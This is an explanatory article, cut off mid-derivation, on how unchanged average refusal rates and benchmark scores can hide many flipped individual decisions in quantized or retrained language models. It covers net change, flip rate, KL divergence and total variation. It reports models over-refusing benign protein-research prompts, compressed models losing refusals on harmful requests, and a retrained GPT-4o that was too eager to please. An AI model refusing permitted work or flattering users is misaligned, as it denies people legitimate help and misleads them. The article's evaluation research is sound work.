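# When average safety metrics hide changes in individual decisions

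## Decision flips and the averages that summarise a model

A decision flip is a case where a changed AI model decides differently from the model it replaced. For example, the new version may answer a request that the old one refused, or get an exam question wrong that the old one got right. Developers mostly judge a changed model by averages, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses. An average can stay the same while many individual decisions change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

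Whether this matters depends on what people need to know. A company that wants a rough idea of how often its chatbot refuses may need only the average. But a reviewer who approved a model based on its responses to particular requests needs to know whether the next version will repeat them, and an unchanged average is no evidence that it will. The reference model is the version that such a reviewer compares a changed model against, usually the one first approved or deployed.

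### How a near-copy takes a model's place

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Running a large model is expensive, so operators compress it. A common method is quantization, which saves memory and time by storing the model's numbers with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Operators can quantize the weights, which are the numbers set during training, or the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has already processed.

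Retraining also produces near-copies of a model. In spring 2025 OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-4o that turned out to be too eager to please. OpenAI later wrote that its offline evaluations had "generally looked good" and that users in a small trial seemed to like the model, although some expert testers had worried about its tone and style.

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes poor responses from its model Claude in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip, each with its own optimisations, and its evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, according to passages that Willison (2025) quotes. Half a year later, users complained about Anthropic's coding tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality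 Complaints* (2026) traces the complaints to three overlapping changes to the product around the model, whose weights had stayed the same. These incidents concern the general quality of responses and don't measure flipped refusals, but they show that a model's behaviour can change in many ways and that routine checks can miss the change.

The new version is supposed to be the same model for practical purposes, and testing it from scratch takes time and money, so developers usually just compare averages. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) note that people assume compression has changed little if the compressed model scores about as well as the original on standard benchmarks. Safety tests may come later or never. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and number format to see whether good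 quality scores could stand in for safety tests. In nine of them, quality improved or stayed within two percentage points of the original, while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. A developer who measured refusals would have caught all nine. The problem is harder when the developer does measure refusals and the rate looks fine.

Regulation also uses benchmark averages. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can sign, lets a provider skip some work, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that the new model's benchmark scores, which measure capabilities rather than refusals, are no higher than the older model's, within a negligible margin. The provider must also foresee no materially different risk scenario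 and know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

### A worked example with 1,000 prompts

Suppose a developer gives 1,000 harmful prompts to the reference model and then to a quantized copy. A judge, either a person or a model, labels each response as a refusal or compliance. Every prompt then falls into one of four cells.

| | Copy refuses | Copy complies | Total |
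|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference model refuses** | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| **Reference model complies** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Total** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The refusal rates come from the table's row and column totals. To fill in the four inner cells, the developer has to pair the two models' responses to each prompt. This requires a record of which response belongs to which prompt, but no extra runs of either model.

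| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate of the reference model | (920 + 30) / 1,000 | 95% |
| Refusal rate of the copy | (920 + 30) / 1,000 | 95% |
| Net change | 95% − 95% | 0 |
| Flip rate | (30 + 30) / 1,000 | 6% |
| Conditional flip rate | 30 / 950 | 3.2% |

The *net change* is the difference between the two average rates, so opposite flips cancel out in it. The *flip rate* is the share of all cases that flip in either direction. Among the requests that the reference model refuses, the *conditional flip rate* is the share that the copy complies with. If a developer publishes only the two refusal rates, readers see 95% for both models and can't tell whether any decisions changed.

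These numbers are invented, but measured ones can look much the same. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested Mixtral-8x7B, a model with downloadable weights, on the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench test set. They ran it first with its cache at the usual 16 bits and then at 4. Mixtral refused 72.7% of the requests both times. But with the 4-bit cache, it complied with about 40 requests it had originally refused, or 10.6% of its original refusals. Since the overall rate did not change, it must also have refused about 40 requests it had originally complied with. With an 8-bit cache, the model lost 3.2% of its refusals, as in the invented example. A language model labelled the responses, and it agreed well but not perfectly with human raters, so some of these flips may be labelling errors.

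The same pattern appears on bias benchmarks, which test whether a model's responses depend on stereotypes about social groups. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that 13 to 14% of responses flipped on two of these benchmarks and 21% on a third, even where quantization had caused no statistically significant change in the aggregate bias score.

Xu and colleagues' main measure, the conditional flip rate, divides by the number of prompts the reference model refused. A prompt it never refused cannot lose its refusal, so counting such prompts dilutes the result. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Mixtral refused only 120 of 320 prompts. With the 4-bit cache, 19 of those 120 refusals became compliance, a conditional flip rate of 15.8%. Dividing by all 320 prompts gives 5.9%. The overall refusal rate nevertheless rose slightly, from 37.5%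 to 38.4%. Anyone comparing published figures also has to check which direction of flip they count, because Xu and colleagues use "flip rate" only for refusals that turn into compliance.

### Which flips do harm

A *harmful flip* is a flip from an acceptable decision to an unacceptable one. If all 1,000 prompts in the example should be refused, the 30 that went from refusal to compliance are harmful flips, and the 30 that went the other way are improvements. The flip rate of 6% counts both kinds.

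Real requests are harder to classify. Suppose a person has just mixed two cleaning products, feels dizzy, and asks which gas this makes and what to do. The reference model tells the person to get into fresh air and call for help, but the copy mistakes the message for a question about making poison gas and refuses. The refusal rate counts this as added caution, although the flip is harmful to the person in danger. For some borderline requests, a careful reviewer would accept either decision, so a flip is neither harmful nor an improvement. Counting harmful flips therefore requires someone to decide which responses are acceptable for each prompt, because the two models' decisions alone don't show which flips are harmful.

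Quantization can produce both kinds of harmful flip in one model. Xu and colleagues also used XSTest, which combines 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones, to catch models that refuse too much. When they quantized the cache of LLaMA-3.1-8B to 3 bits, the model complied with 6.8% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. The share of safe prompts it refused rose from 7.6% to 30.4%. Testing only harmful prompts would have revealed the lost refusals but not this larger deterioration.

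The reference model is only a baseline, and its decisions can be wrong. In the worked example, both models comply with the same 20 harmful prompts. These are 20 failures, but they don't add to the flip rate because the models agree. If the copy also refused those prompts, it would be safer but have a higher flip rate. The value of agreeing with the reference model depends partly on why the model was changed. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement, so any departure from the original counts against it. Retraining is usually meant to improve a model, and for that case *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the new model imitate the old one only where the old one was right.

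A flip on an everyday question can also cause problems. In *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) point out that people who work with a model learn which cases they can trust it on. If an update introduces errors on those cases, their experience misleads them, even if the new model is more accurate overall.

### Where the terms come from

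Researchers studied this problem well before chatbots. Madani and colleagues wrote of "disagreement" between models in 2004, as *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) notes. In 2016 Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate*, defined *churn* as the expected percentage of cases on which two successive classifiers differ, which is the same as the flip rate. They showed that churn between a classifier with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91% can be as low as 1% or as high as 19%. Measuring churn requires only the two sets of predictions, not the correct answers. In 2020 Yan and colleagues added the term *negative flips* for cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In their tests, two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point both scored 78.3% but disagreed on 10.4% of the images. In 2024 Dutta and colleagues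 reported *flips* in compressed language models whose benchmark accuracy had hardly changed. They count answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but not changes from one wrong answer to another. Changes between wrong answers can occur in multiple-choice questions but not in refusal decisions, which have only two outcomes.

### What each average averages over

Five summary measures are common when developers compare a changed model with its reference model, and they do not all average over the same things.

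- **Refusal rate** is the share of a set of prompts that a model declines to answer. It averages a yes-or-no label over prompts, so its value depends on which prompts are in the set.
- **Perplexity** measures how well a model predicts a given text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token, so the average runs over tokens, usually those of ordinary prose.
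- **KL divergence** measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution lies from another. At each point in a text both models assign a probability to every possible next token, and developers usually average the divergence between the two distributions over tokens or prompts.
- **Total variation** is half the summed absolute difference between two probability distributions, and it equals the largest change in the probability of any event. If it is 0.05 for the responses to one prompt, the chance of a refusal on that prompt has changed by at most five percentage points; an average over many prompts gives no such guarantee for each of them.
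- **Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all the answers to which a perfectly calibrated model gives a probability of 80%, exactly 80% are correct, and calibration error averages the departures from this ideal over groups of cases.

Perplexity is calculated for each model separately, so the developer compares two averages, as with refusal rates. KL divergence and total variation compare the two models at every position before averaging, so differences in opposite directions cannot cancel. However, thousands of tiny differences can still dilute a few large ones in the average.

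Two of these measures barely changed when Mistral-7B, another model that Xu and colleagues tested, used a 4-bit cache. Its perplexity on encyclopedia text rose 3%, from 5.22 to 5.37, and its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 63.1% to 61.9%. However, it complied with 50 of the 328 requests it had originally refused.

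## How opposite changes cancel in a refusal rate or accuracy score

### Net change and flip rate

Suppose a developer gives the same prompts to a reference model and a changed model. Let *r₁* be the share of prompts that the reference model refuses and *r₂* the share that the changed model refuses. Some prompts go from refusal to compliance; call their share *L*, for lost refusals. Others go from compliance to refusal; call their share *G*, for gained refusals. Then:

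- net change = *r₂* − *r₁* = *G* − *L*
- flip rate = *G* + *L*

Readers need both the flip rate and the net change to work out *L*, the share of prompts on which the model stopped refusing: *L* = (flip rate − net change) / 2. If a developer reports a flip rate of 6% and a net change of +2 points, the model stopped refusing on 2% of the prompts and started refusing on 4%. The same formula works for accuracy, with right answers in place of refusals.

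### What two averages reveal about flips

Developers often publish only *r₁* and *r₂*, which limit the flip rate but usually leave a wide range of possible values. Let *s* be the share of prompts that both models refuse. Then *L* = *r₁* − *s* and *G* = *r₂* − *s*, so the flip rate is *r₁* + *r₂* − 2*s*, which readers can't calculate without knowing *s*.

The models cannot both refuse more prompts than the less cautious one refuses alone, so *s* is at most the smaller of the two rates. This gives the lowest possible flip rate. The highest comes from making *s* as small as possible. It can't be negative, and if the two rates add up to more than 100%, the two sets of refused prompts must overlap by at least the excess. The result is:

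|*r₁* − *r₂*| ≤ flip rate ≤ the smaller of *r₁* + *r₂* and 2 − *r₁* − *r₂*

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) derive the same limits in terms of agreement to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. They also calculate how often two decision makers would agree if their decisions were unrelated. Subtracting that figure from 100% gives the flip rate for two unrelated models.

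| Refusal rates | Lowest flip rate | Flip rate of two unrelated models | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 72.7% and 72.7% | 0% | 39.7% | 54.6% |
| 95% and 93% | 2% | 11.3% | 12% |
| 95% and 95% | 0% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 99% and 99% | 0% | 1.98% | 2% |

Two models with equal averages can therefore agree on every case or agree no more often than chance would produce. Unequal averages also allow different levels of agreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are unrelated, they make the same error on 0.5% of cases, and the flip rate is 14%. If their errors overlap as much as possible, they make the same error on 5% of cases, and the flip rate is 5%.

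The table also shows why a flip rate is hard to interpret without the two averages. In the invented example with 1,000 prompts, 6% of decisions flipped, but two unrelated models that each refuse 95% of prompts would differ on only 9.5%. Mixtral with a 4-bit cache flipped on about 15% of the AdvBench requests, where unrelated models would have differed on about 40%. Geirhos and colleagues correct for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two decision makers agree exactly as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa is 0.37 for the invented copy and about 0.61 for Mixtral. So Mixtral kept more of its original pattern of decisions than the invented copy did, although it flipped on more than twice as large a share of the prompts.

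High refusal rates limit how many decisions can differ between two models, but not how serious those differences are. If two models each refuse 99% of 1,000 harmful prompts, at most 20 decisions differ. If all 20 do, the ten prompts that only the reference model answers might be requests for insults, while the ten that only the changed model answers might be requests for help with a nerve agent. The share of prompts on which a refusal is lost can be as large as 1 − *r₂* (or *r₁*, if that is smaller), so only a changed model that refuses every test prompt is certain to have lost no refusals.

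### Why opposite flips tend to balance

In practice, flips in the two directions often nearly balance when two models are similar. A small change, such as rounding the model's numbers, slightly raises the probability of refusal on some prompts and slightly lowers it on the rest. Only prompts on which the model was nearly undecided can flip. If about as many of these leaned slightly towards refusal as towards compliance, and the shifts favour neither direction, then about as many prompts flip to refusal as to compliance.

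Flips that go either way at random can nearly cancel in the refusal rate. Suppose 60 of 1,000 decisions flip, and each flip is independently and equally likely to add or remove a refusal. The difference between gained and lost refusals then has a standard deviation of √60, or about 8 prompts, which is 0.8 percentage points of the refusal rate. With 10,000 prompts and 600 flips, the standard deviation is about 24 prompts, or 0.24 points. A longer test therefore tends to bring the two refusal rates closer together, even though 6% of decisions still flip.

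Opposite changes no longer cancel out when most of them go in one direction. Xu and colleagues also found both cases in a single model, Mistral-7B. When they cut its cache to 3 bits, it complied with about 56 of the 328 AdvBench requests it had originally refused. But it also refused about 58 that it had originally complied with, so its refusal rate rose slightly, from 63.1% to 63.5%, which hid the lost refusals. At 2 bits it lost about 263 refusals and gained only about 27, and the damage was obvious because the refusal rate fell to 17.7%.

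### Cancellation in benchmark scores

Dutta and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in compressed language models. They applied six quantization methods to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and ran seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one method, which kept the weights at 8 bits and the intermediate values at 16, caused hardly any flips. The researchers also tried removing layers from the end of a Llama 2 model. As they removed more, its accuracy on exam questions changed little at first, while flips rose almost linearly.

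Harder tasks produced more flips. One 4-bit method flipped 8 to 16% of answers on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, but only 3 to 6% on an easier test of physical common sense. On mathematical word problems, where a model has to write out several steps, 12 to 30% of answers flipped. Larger models had fewer flips, although 3 to 8% of answers still flipped when the largest Llama 2 model was stored at 4 bits.

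On four-option multiple-choice questions, gains and losses in accuracy can nearly balance because wrong answers change more often than right ones. A right answer that changes always becomes wrong, but a wrong answer that changes has only about a one-in-three chance of becoming right. Dutta and colleagues explain the near-balance by the decision margin, here the gap in probability between the model's two most probable options. Answers with a smaller margin change more easily. For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. With 4-bit storage, 5.0% of the right answers changed, against 13.2% of the wrong ones.

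How closely the gains and losses balance depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and its answers change at those two rates. It then loses right answers on 3.0% of all questions. Its wrong answers change on another 5.3% of all questions, and if a third of these become right, the model gains 1.8%. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 4.8% of the answers switch between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues report that the share of changed wrong answers that become right is usually above a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely, which brings the gains and losses even closer.

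Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. Dutta and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that a model gave to each token of Wikipedia text before and after quantization. The differences looked like random noise centred on zero, so the increases and decreases offset each other in the average.

Dutta and colleagues describe these flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not make responses visibly worse for users. They had GPT-4 grade responses to 80 two-part questions on a ten-point scale. The largest Llama 2 model scored 7.43 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 after it. A 4-bit version that was asked to list only books published after 1980 included some from 1954. But some of the smaller models scored slightly higher after compression, which the researchers attributed to noise in the grading.

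#### A record of 1,707 comparisons

Two years later, Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected a much larger record from published results on individual test questions. Each of its 1,707 pairs compares a compressed model with its original on one task, and the models range from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Singh matched the questions by exact wording. The median flip rate was about five times the median net change in accuracy.

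| Source of the compressed models | Pairs | Median flip rate | Median net change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community versions of models from around 2023 | 1,398 | 13.7% | 2.6 points | 5.2 |
| Neural Magic and Red Hat versions of Llama 3.1 | 309 | 4.8% | 0.9 points | 5.2 |
| All | 1,707 | 12.0% | 2.2 points | 5.4 |

The newer compressed models flipped about a third as many answers as the older ones, but their net changes shrank by the same factor, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have understated the changes as much as before. The ratio of flipped answers to net change depends on how one calculates it. The median ratio across pairs is 3.85, excluding pairs whose net change is zero.

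In all 145 of those pairs, the compressed model and its original have exactly the same accuracy, yet in 128 of them they get different questions right. The median flip rate across the 145 pairs is 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a compressed 7-billion-parameter model and its original each answered 42.9% of 198 high-school geography questions correctly. Compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right, 17.17% of the questions each way. A statistical test for a difference in accuracy correctly finds none, although more than a third of the answers changed between right and wrong. Singh notes that an exact tie is easier to reach by chance on such a short test, so this case illustrates the mechanism but not the typical amount of change.

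The factor of five also depends on test length. Most pairs in the record (1,311) cover single MMLU subjects, which average about 250 questions. The median flip rate on these is 14%, or about 35 questions. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, the net change would have a standard deviation of about six questions, or 2.4 points. The median net change in the whole record is 2.2 points, so many of the net changes are no larger than chance alone could produce. On longer tests, the net change could be smaller at the same flip rate.

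Singh argues that opposite changes cancel most completely when two models are most alike, and tested this by comparing two 4-bit versions of the same model, compressed with different quantization methods, GPTQ and AWQ. Both methods need a sample of text to tune the compression, so Singh gave them identical samples and repeated the comparison with five different ones. On 1,000 mathematical word problems, the two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 74.3% and 73.7% on average. The first version was right and the second wrong on 9.1% of the problems, and the reverse was true on 8.5%. Which version scored higher depended on the sample. This was the most extreme of eight such comparisons; in the median one, the flip rate was 12.7 times the net change. These results support Singh's argument, but the tests were also longer than most in the public record, which by itself tends to raise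 the ratio.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) also reports that quantized models usually behave differently from their originals even when accuracy and perplexity stay the same. The same pattern appears between model generations. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two generations of Llama and two of Qwen the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each, to separate reliable changes from chance variation. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3. Most questions showed no reliable change, and on over half of them the models were almost always right or almost always wrong. On the remaining questions, where answers varied more, Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 34% and reliably worse on 28%. The newer Qwen scored 2.8 points higher than the older one, improving on 47% of such questions and getting worse on 39%.

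All of these results concern right or wrong answers to benchmark questions, not refusals. They show how easily opposite changes cancel in an average, but they don't measure a model's rate of lost refusals. Singh's record covers only models that volunteers submitted to a public leaderboard and models that one vendor tested itself, so it is not a random sample of compressed models.

### Refusal rates over prompts of mixed risk

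When a test includes both dangerous and safe prompts, a model can start answering some dangerous prompts and refusing an equal number of safe ones without changing its overall refusal rate, even though both kinds of flips are harmful.

Suppose a test has 500 safe and 500 dangerous prompts. The reference model refuses 50 of the safe prompts and 450 of the dangerous ones. The changed model refuses 150 of the safe prompts and 350 of the dangerous ones. Both models refuse 50% of all prompts, even though at least 20% of the decisions changed for the worse. The changed model refuses at least 100 safe prompts that the reference model answered, and answers at least 100 dangerous prompts that the reference model refused.

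In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured how well models tell safe requests from dangerous ones in protein design. They wrote 47 sets of three closely matched prompts, 141 in all. The three prompts in a set describe the same kind of task and differ mainly in the protein involved:

- A **benign** prompt concerns a human protein with no known security risk.
- A **borderline** prompt concerns a protein from a dangerous pathogen, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.
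- A **dual-use** prompt concerns a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms, so the work could serve medicine or weapons.

In May 2026, 19 models received each prompt five times. A panel of three language models labelled the responses from most of these models. The refusal rate includes both outright refusals and responses that deflect the request.

They measured how well a model separates the tiers with *Youden's J*, the share of dual-use prompts it refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. A model scores 1 if it refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. If we treat the dangerous prompts in the invented 1,000-prompt example as the dual-use tier, J falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while the refusal rate stays at 50%.

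| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

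Kimi K2.6 ranks first by overall refusal rate, and Grok 4.20 ranks seventh. Grok ranks first by Youden's J and Kimi thirteenth, because Kimi refuses almost everything, including ordinary research on human proteins. Grok is not necessarily the safest choice for every purpose, since it complied with some of the dual-use prompts and the Claude models complied with none. J gives equal weight to the refusal rate on each tier, but a laboratory and a security agency might weigh them differently.

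The ranking also depends on which prompts count as dangerous. The dual-use prompts have a legitimate research purpose, so refusing them is not always right. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 15 further prompts that openly ask for help in causing harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of these, and its J rises from 0.13 to 0.92 when they replace the dual-use prompts. GPT-5.4 Mini refused only 10.7%, and its J drops from 0.38 to 0.06.

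Refusal rates can also change with an operator's instructions. Weidener and colleagues tested five of the models with four other sets of instructions on a subset of 36 prompts. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, but the other three models' rates varied by 27 to 87 points, mostly because one set included an instruction to refuse when in doubt. The scores in the table therefore describe each model under one set of instructions.

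Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both refused 75.0% of the prompts in the study. The equal rates reflect real stability, since only three of 703 paired responses went from refusal to compliance and three went the other way. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, 112 responses became refusals and only one became compliance, so almost nothing cancelled and the overall refusal rate rose to 90.9%. Weidener and colleagues took the majority decision over the five attempts at each prompt and found that 21 of the 23 newly refused prompts were benign, so the rise was not the improvement it would have been on a test made up only of harmful prompts. J fell from 0.67 to 0.23. The change may come from a policy filter in Anthropic's service rather than the model's weights, since nearly all refusals by the Claude models carried the same reason label.

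Youden's J prevents refusals of safe prompts from offsetting failures to refuse dangerous ones, but opposite changes in decisions can still cancel within each tier. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts. A successor with the same rate could decide differently on up to 36.6% of them, and J would stay the same if the benign refusal rate also stayed the same. Such changes can't cancel among the three Opus versions on the dual-use prompts, because each version refused all of them.

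## What a KL divergence says about changed decisions

Developers often publish a compressed model's KL divergence from the original model, a measure in which opposite changes can't cancel out. In 2024, Dutta and colleagues proposed that developers report it together with flips. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.981 on MMLU, so compressed models with a larger divergence almost always had more flips. But a reader can't use a rank correlation to work out how many decisions changed at a given divergence, such as 0.01 nats. That number depends on the model, the text and how the developer averaged the divergence.

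### The formulas

Let *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) be the probabilities that the reference model and the changed model give to *v* as the next token. At each position in a text:

- KL divergence = Σ *p*(*v*) ln [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]
- total variation = ½ Σ |*p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)|
- flip = 1 if the two models' most probable tokens differ, and 0 if they are the same

The sums run over the whole vocabulary. Averaging each quantity over all positions gives the mean KL divergence, the mean total variation and the flip rate of the top choice. The top choice is the most probable token, which a model always outputs when random sampling is off. Swapping the two models changes the KL divergence but not the total variation. The reference model usually comes first, so the tokens to which it assigns high probability carry the most weight in the KL divergence.

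### A choice between refusing and complying

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply. In one case, compression lowers the probability of refusal from 0.51 to 0.49. The KL divergence is 0.51 ln(0.51/0.49) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.51), or about 0.0008 nats. In another case, the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.90, and the divergence is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.10), or about 0.071 nats.

| Probability of refusal | KL divergence | Total variation | Top choice |
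|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.0008 nats | 0.02 | changes to compliance |
| 0.99 → 0.90 | 0.071 nats | 0.09 | stays refusal |

The second change has almost 90 times the divergence of the first, yet only the first flips the model's top choice. That flip changes the response if the operator always takes the top choice. If the operator samples responses at random instead, the second change raises the chance of compliance from 1% to 10%, which could matter far more on a dangerous request than the first change's rise from 49% to 51%.

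### Why flips grow with the square root of KL

A model calculates its probabilities from scores called logits, one for each token, and compression adds a small error to each score. The decision margin here is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two leading tokens. It is 0.04 when the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, and about 4.6 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. The square root then follows in four steps:

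1. If the errors in the scores double, the typical shift in the margin also doubles.
2. The top choice flips only if the shift favours the runner-up and is larger than the margin. When small margins are about equally common at every size, doubling the shift doubles the number of positions that can flip. Flips therefore grow in proportion to the size of the error.
3. KL divergence grows with the square of the error. It is zero when the two models agree and can never be negative, so zero is the bottom of a smooth curve, and near its bottom such a curve rises with the square of the distance. With two options, a shift of *ε* in the margin costs about ½*p*(1 − *p*)*ε*² nats. In the first case above, the margin moves from +0.04 to −0.04, so *ε* is 0.08 and the formula gives ½ × 0.25 × 0.0064 = 0.0008 nats.
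4. If flips grow with *ε* and KL grows with *ε*², flips grow with the square root of KL.

Cutting the KL divergence to a quarter therefore only halves the number of flips. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, observed this pattern in Gemma 3 models that Google had retrained to tolerate 4-bit storage. The retraining reduced their divergence from the original models to 29–57% of what ordinary 4-bit storage causes, but flips fell only to 55–77%, close to the square roots of those figures.

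The rule is approximate. When Felicio fitted the exponent separately for each model and set of texts, it ranged from 0.46 to 0.58 and often differed reliably from one half. The rule works from about 0.001 to 0.25 nats, which for simple rounding covers 8-bit to 5-bit storage and most 4-bit models. At higher divergences it increasingly underestimates flips. It fails completely at 2 bits, where 94 to 100% of the top choices already change, so few more can flip.

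### How averaging distorts the reading

The square root applies at each token, but developers publish the mean divergence over all tokens, and the square root of that mean can differ from the mean of the per-token square roots. Suppose two compressed models both have a mean divergence of 0.01 nats. In one, every token has a divergence of 0.01 nats. In the other, 4% of the tokens have a divergence of 0.25 nats and the rest have none.

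| | Spread evenly | Carried by 4% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean KL divergence | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats |
| Square root of the mean | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean of the square roots | 0.1 | 0.02 |

If the flip rate at each token is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence there, the second model has a fifth as many flips as the first. Using the square root of the published mean instead would give the same estimate for both models.

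Felicio divides the mean of the roots by the root of the mean and calls the result the *Jensen factor*. It is 1 for the first model and 0.2 for the second. On mathematical word problems, the median was 0.38, because the models predicted most tokens with near certainty and a few uncertain tokens accounted for most of the divergence. On natural text from Wikipedia, where more tokens are uncertain, the median was 0.75. Differences in this factor explained about 70% of the variation in the number of flips for a given root of KL.

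The distortion matters in practice. Across models and texts, the flip rate was between 0.13 and 0.565 times the square root of the mean KL. A published mean KL of 0.01 nats could therefore mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of top choices changed. Total variation doesn't have this problem because, for small changes, it grows in proportion to the error at every token. A developer could also average the square root of each token's KL, but reports rarely give either figure.

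### Flips per unit of total variation

Felicio compared 802 altered copies of 19 open-weight models with their originals. The models had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. There were nine kinds of alteration: three ways of quantizing the weights, quantizing the KV cache, three ways of pruning (setting weights to zero), removing whole layers, and adding random noise.

The texts included mathematical word problems, exam questions and Wikipedia passages. For most of them, the original model wrote a response, and then both models predicted each next token of that response. This method, called *teacher forcing*, keeps the two models on the same text even after their predictions differ, so one early difference can't cause a string of later ones.

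The ratio of flip rate to mean total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A mean total variation of 0.03 therefore corresponds to roughly 3% of top choices changing. The ratio varied somewhat with the text, from 1.00 on word problems to 1.21 on natural text.

To see which measure is safer for comparing models, Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with the smaller divergence had more flips. A reader who picked the copy with the smaller number would choose wrongly in these cases:

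| Copies compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same original model, same texts | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same original model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL is therefore a good guide to which compressed version of a model changes more decisions when a developer compares the versions on the same text in one report. In about one in ten comparisons across reports, the version with the lower KL changes more decisions.

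Comparing reports is even harder when they estimate KL differently, so readers need to know how each figure was obtained before comparing them. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated KL from the probabilities that models give to 10,000 whole texts. Their median was 0.44 bits per byte for 8-bit quantization, 0.49 for 4-bit and 0.40 for fine-tuning, against 2.2 for randomly chosen pairs of models. Since 0.44 bits is about 0.3 nats and a token usually covers several bytes, their 8-bit median is more than 0.3 nats per token. Felicio's median for 8-bit rounding was 0.0009 nats per token, hundreds of times smaller. Felicio's 4-bit median was over a hundred times the 8-bit one, while Kishino and colleagues found almost no difference between the two. The studies used different models, quantization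 methods and estimators, and it is unclear how much of the gap each of these explains.

Rounding errors can also make a very small KL divergence inaccurate. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, a 2026 paper, reports that low-precision arithmetic gave wrong values for 8-bit models.

The paper found errors of at least 1% on more than 96% of tokens even with a corrected formula, because the model's probabilities had lost precision before the calculation began.

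### How much total variation a flip requires

Felicio also proves that a flip at any position requires a total variation of at least half the probability margin there, which is the difference between the probabilities of the reference model's two leading tokens. For another token to overtake the leader, the leader's loss and the other token's gain must add up to at least this margin. Neither can exceed the total variation, so their sum can't exceed twice the total variation.

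In the two-option example, a probability of 0.51 leaves a margin of 0.02, and a total variation of 0.01 is enough to reach a tie. With a probability of 0.99, the margin is 0.98 and a flip requires a total variation of at least 0.49, so the actual change of 0.09 was far too small to flip the decision.

The lemma also limits the flip rate over a whole text. Choose any margin *h*, and let *F*(*h*) be the share of positions with a smaller margin. Then:

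flip rate ≤ *F*(*h*) + 2 × mean total variation / *h*

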